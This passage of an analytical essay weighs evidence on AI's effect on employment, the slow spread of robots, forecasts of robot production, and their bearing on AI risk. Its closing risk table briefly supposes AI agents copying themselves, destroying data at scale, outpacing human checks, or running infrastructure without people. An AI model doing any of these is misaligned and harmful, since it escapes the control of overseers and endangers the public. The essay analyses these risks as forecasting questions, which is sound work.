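So far, the job figures look much as the analogy predicts. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no sign of widespread job losses in monthly payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in these records rose by about 6 percent, and employment in the fifth of occupations whose tasks AI can do most easily rose by about 4 percent. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The bank Goldman Sachs, however, thinks the layoffs are only delayed and expects employers to keep hiring and firing little for another year, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The AI layoff wave never arrived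 in 2026*.

Young workers are the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment in the first group is 19 percent below what it would be had it kept pace with the second (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15 percent a year earlier, and it comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap.

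Irwin and Brown (*1m+ missing jobs*, 2026) reported in November that the US has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implies, and that AI's effects may be showing up as slower hiring. Their estimate assumes the old trend would have continued, which nobody can check.

Job counts were a poor measure of automation among cleaners because they also depend on how much work there is, and they are an even worse measure of how fast AI is spreading. The number of jobs can hold steady with almost no automation or with a lot of it. Shops kept their stockers because robots weren't stocking the shelves. In software, AI already writes a great deal of the code, yet employment in occupations exposed to AI has not generally collapsed.

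### Software needs no body

Someone has to build a robot, ship it and fit it to a building before it does any work, whereas a new AI model can reach every customer with an internet connection on the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that access isn't the same as use, but in programming, use followed quickly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, software developers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of their release. Medical AI that matches doctors in research often needs three to five more years for approval, integration and training.

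Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone furthest in using AI to write its code. In a filing to the US securities regulator, it said Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a software engineering test on which the best AI score rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. Counted from the end of 2024, the deployment gap at Anthropic was less than two years, compared with almost ten so far for stocking shelves.

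Anthropic is an extreme case. It makes the AI tool it uses, its engineers know the tool as well as anyone, and it can change how it works quickly. Its programming also meets the conditions that helped robots succeed at unloading trailers. Automatic tests can show whether much of the code works, the model can run all day, an engineer is there when it gets stuck, and the company controls the environment it works in. Few hospitals or law firms have all these advantages.

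The share of code is also a poor measure of the share of the work. The same filing says that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Engineers who still wrote as much by hand as in 2024 would now account for only about 2 percent of the total. Nearly all of Claude's code must therefore be additional to what engineers wrote in 2024, and the filing's figures don't show how much of it is useful. Research is less automated than coding. Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work in August, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The August estimate relied on ratings by the company's own models.

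People can also adopt a tool before it helps them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools are much better now, but the trial is a good reason not to treat users' enthusiasm for a tool as evidence that it helps them.

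Other office work may take longer to automate. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a writer at Epoch AI describes giving AI three tasks from his own job in February 2026. The AI built a working web page for an economic model, but many of the results were wrong. It wrote an article with so many small errors that he preferred to start again. When he asked it to copy a finished article onto a website, it copied the main text but made up the footnotes. For each task, he gave a date by which he thought AI had an even chance of succeeding on its first try. The dates ranged from late 2027 to early 2029. Today's models are better than the ones he used.

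He didn't expect to lose his job when that happened, because he would move on to whatever AI still couldn't do. He warned that forecasters who reason that "job X is just doing Y" will probably predict dates that are too early. Brain made this mistake about vision, and it is just as easy to make about office work. The second premise therefore holds for mental as well as physical work. The third fails in at least one large field, where the other needs took a couple of years to meet.

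### Could AI speed up the slow steps?

Better machine vision could recognise a glass but couldn't design a gripper to hold it. Advanced AI might be able to design the gripper, write the control software, plan the installation and work out why the robot keeps dropping things. If so, the fourth premise is wrong, and the slow spread of robots so far is a poor guide to how fast they will spread in future.

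Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, sets out this view in detail in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). His argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He says current systems aren't close to it. He argues that AGI will be able to control robots, because doing every remote job already requires spatial reasoning and real-time control. He doesn't think hardware is an obstacle, since people have long done skilled work through remote-controlled arms.

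The mock supermarket provides some evidence against Binder on hardware, because the robot there was much slower than a clerk even when a person controlled it. His best reply is that robots won't have to work at stations designed for people, since a factory could mount each tool directly on an arm and do without fingers. That is plausible for a new factory, but much less so for a bathroom full of a guest's belongings.

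He is also too optimistic about cost. His example is a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock and pays for itself in six weeks. If that robot worked at half human speed and cost as much to deploy, maintain and supervise as the warehouse humanoid Digit, it would pay for itself in about eight months, which is still quick. If it also worked only one shift a day, it would never pay for itself, because upkeep alone would cost more than the labour it saved.

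Binder then asks how fast an economy could grow if it could manufacture its own workers. He uses input-output tables, the US government's record of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today there is little point in building more factories than people can staff. If robots did the work, the economy could use most of its output to build more robots, factories and power stations. Binder calculates that with 2017 production methods and no new inventions, physical output could double about every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays.

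The beginning would be slower, because almost none of the necessary machines exist yet. Electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought discuss the case for much faster growth, with physical output doubling every week, and the limits that natural resources would set.

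Binder argues that output could still grow enormously if a few tasks resisted automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, he says, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of people. But as with the hotel cleaner's five tasks, most of the gain comes from automating the last few, since automating half of all tasks only doubles output.

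His argument also sets aside most physical service jobs, because the growth he describes depends on construction, machining and assembly. He says it makes no difference to the growth rate whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters, and the same reasoning applies to hotel cleaners. He thinks factories might even employ more people during the first boom than before it. An industrial explosion could therefore be well under way while people still cleaned hotel rooms.

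### Factories, parts and testing time

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates how quickly manufacturers could build robots if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It assumes that human engineers and managers run the expansion and does not include robots building other robots, so its figures are a useful check on the more dramatic scenarios.

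They estimate that about 16,000 humanoids were produced in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Counterpoint's later count of about 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 fits that pace almost exactly. But Denain and Rivière distrust the trend because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

Wars give some idea of how fast production can speed up. US output of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with huge government spending. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large.

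Factories are one limit. A new one takes six to nine months to build in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an old car plant can take less than a year. Building 10 million humanoids a year would need the floor space of about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

The supply of parts is the other limit, especially precision reducers. These gears let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A basic humanoid needs about six reducers of one type and four of another. The world makes about 3 million of the first type and 2 million of the second a year, enough for about 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. Suppliers can expand, but robots with more elaborate hands could need three times as many reducers each.

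If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and more than 15 million unlikely. At 3 million a year, building one robot for each stocker, cleaner and painter in the US would take the world's entire output for two years.

Testing also takes time, though running more robots shortens some of it. Ruling out an accident rate of one in 100,000 takes 300,000 accident-free attempts. At 125 items an hour, that would be 100 days of non-stop work for one robot, or one day for 100 robots. But a fault from wear that appears after 5,000 hours of use takes about 200 days to find, however many robots are running, unless engineers can reproduce the wear faster.

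AI can shorten the parts of integration that consist of thinking. The Korean motor factory needed more than a year of engineering for one workstation. If half of that time went on design and programming, and half on deliveries, installation and physical trials, an AI that did the first half instantly would cut the total to about six months. To save more time, it would have to reduce the number of trials or speed them up. The fourth premise is therefore probably wrong, but the first few million robots would still take years rather than weeks because of the time needed for factories, parts and trials.

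### AI with human hands

Physical work could also change without better robots, if AI told people what to do. Davidson and MacAskill expect this to be the first of three phases in an industrial explosion, followed by machines that can reproduce themselves and then manufacturing with atomic precision.

Brain imagined the same order in *Manna*. A program called Manna first gives instructions to the staff of a fast-food restaurant, and nobody thinks of it as a robot because it is only software on a computer. When robots that can see arrive, the restaurant chain replaces its staff with them, and Manna instructs the robots instead. The first step needed no advance in vision, so it could have come true even though Brain's main forecast failed.

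Some advanced AI has already spread as slowly. Amazon's shelf-carrying robots, DHL's trailer unloaders and Waymo's taxis all rely on people to do by hand the steps the machines can't.

How much AI direction helps depends on what limits the worker. If a cleaner spends 30 minutes on a room and perfect planning would save her three, she could clean 11 percent more rooms, a useful but modest gain. Knowing what to do is a large part of repairing a boiler or finding a fault in a building's wiring, so a novice with a camera and a good AI adviser might soon do some of what now takes years of training. If so, AI would change skilled trades before it changed cleaning and shelf-stocking, which most people can already learn quickly. It could lower skilled workers' pay without removing any jobs, and this would not appear in the government's count of employees.

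### Current forecasts for manual work

Recent forecasts for robots doing manual work are far apart, partly because they answer different questions.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | US Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2% more janitors and building cleaners in 2034 than in 2024 | No great change in how employers clean |
| September 2025 | Rodney Brooks | Profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away | Robots need a sense of touch that nobody knows how to give them |
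| April 2026 | Denain and Rivière | 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable | Robots that can do most manual tasks, and a surge in demand at the end of 2027 |
| August 2026 | Binder | Tens of millions of robots within a few years of AGI | AI that can do all mental work; no date given |
| 2026 | Agility Robotics | About 7,000 of its robots at work in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035 | The company's own sales |

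Several of these predictions could come true together. Binder doesn't say when AGI will arrive, and Denain and Rivière describe what factories could do after a breakthrough without predicting one. But Brooks and the optimists contradict each other. *What Would You Do if Labor Was Free?*, a 2026 robotics newsletter, points to new general-purpose robots priced below $10,000 and concludes that the main barrier is now intelligence, not cost. It calls cheap robot labour "practically guaranteed" if current trends continue. Brooks thinks no amount of intelligence trained on video will make up for missing touch.

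The evidence so far does not fully support either side. Robots have done some precise work without a sense of touch, but nobody has yet shown one scrubbing unfamiliar bathrooms. Brain's record is a reason to be particularly cautious about the newsletter's argument, which assumes that only one barrier remains and that everything else will follow once it is removed.

Binder puts the arrival of AGI anywhere from 2030 to 2050, and regards the time AI takes to spread as a "rounding error" beside that uncertainty. That is reasonable for someone asking what the world will look like in 2060, but a delay of a few years matters a great deal to a government planning the next five years or a 25-year-old choosing a trade.

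### What this means for forecasts of AI risk

Some of the dangers that people fear from advanced AI depend on robots, and others need only software.

| Danger | Does it need capable robots? |
|---|---|
| AI used to break into computer systems | No |
| An AI agent that copies itself or destroys data on a huge scale | No |
| AI research that moves faster than people can check it | No, though it needs computer chips, which still come from factories that employ people |
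| AI that helps someone make a weapon | Usually not, because that person can do the physical work |
| A state that no longer needs its people as workers or soldiers | Yes, for the most part |
| An AI that could keep power stations and factories running without people | Yes |
| Mass loss of manual jobs | Yes |

Binder is most worried about the dangers at the bottom of the table. He argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation would remove that need. Slow progress in robotics would delay this, but it would do very little to delay the dangers at the top. Binder notes that the US government put temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of its hacking ability, which doesn't depend on robots.

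Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the risks of AI, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment, so slow spread gives society time to respond. This argument works well for accidents with ordinary products but less well for deliberate misuse, where the harm depends on the most dangerous user rather than the typical one. If 1 percent of firms adopt a tool, its economic effect may be too small to measure, but one criminal group among the early users could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside military uses as needing a separate analysis.

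Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest for AI used inside the companies that make it. Claude's work on Anthropic's own research is deployment, and it can speed up development of the next model even if hospitals and hotels change nothing. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported on 3 November that the company thought drastic acceleration through AI was imminent. A week later Anthropic said it had reached the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expects from future models and not on what it has observed from current ones. If that expectation is right, this is the case in which Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong.

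The lack of robots in hotels and shops is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI is improving. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid and slow AI progress are equally likely. She expects a 95 percent chance that shops would still have very few stocking robots in 2026 if progress were slow, and a 90 percent chance if it were rapid, because many other things have to go right before shops use them. Seeing few robots should then lower her estimate of rapid progress only from 50 to 49 percent. Anyone who judged machine vision by the number of people stocking shelves between 2012 and 2017 would have missed its progress.

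The slow spread of robots is much better evidence about robots than about other kinds of AI. It should make forecasters doubt early dates for dangers that depend on robots, unless AI has by then shown that it can speed up the engineering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, policies may be premature if they assume rapid deployment and too weak if they assume slow adoption. A government can plan for different speeds by preparing for AI-assisted hacking now and watching factory orders for precision gears to see whether a robot boom is coming.
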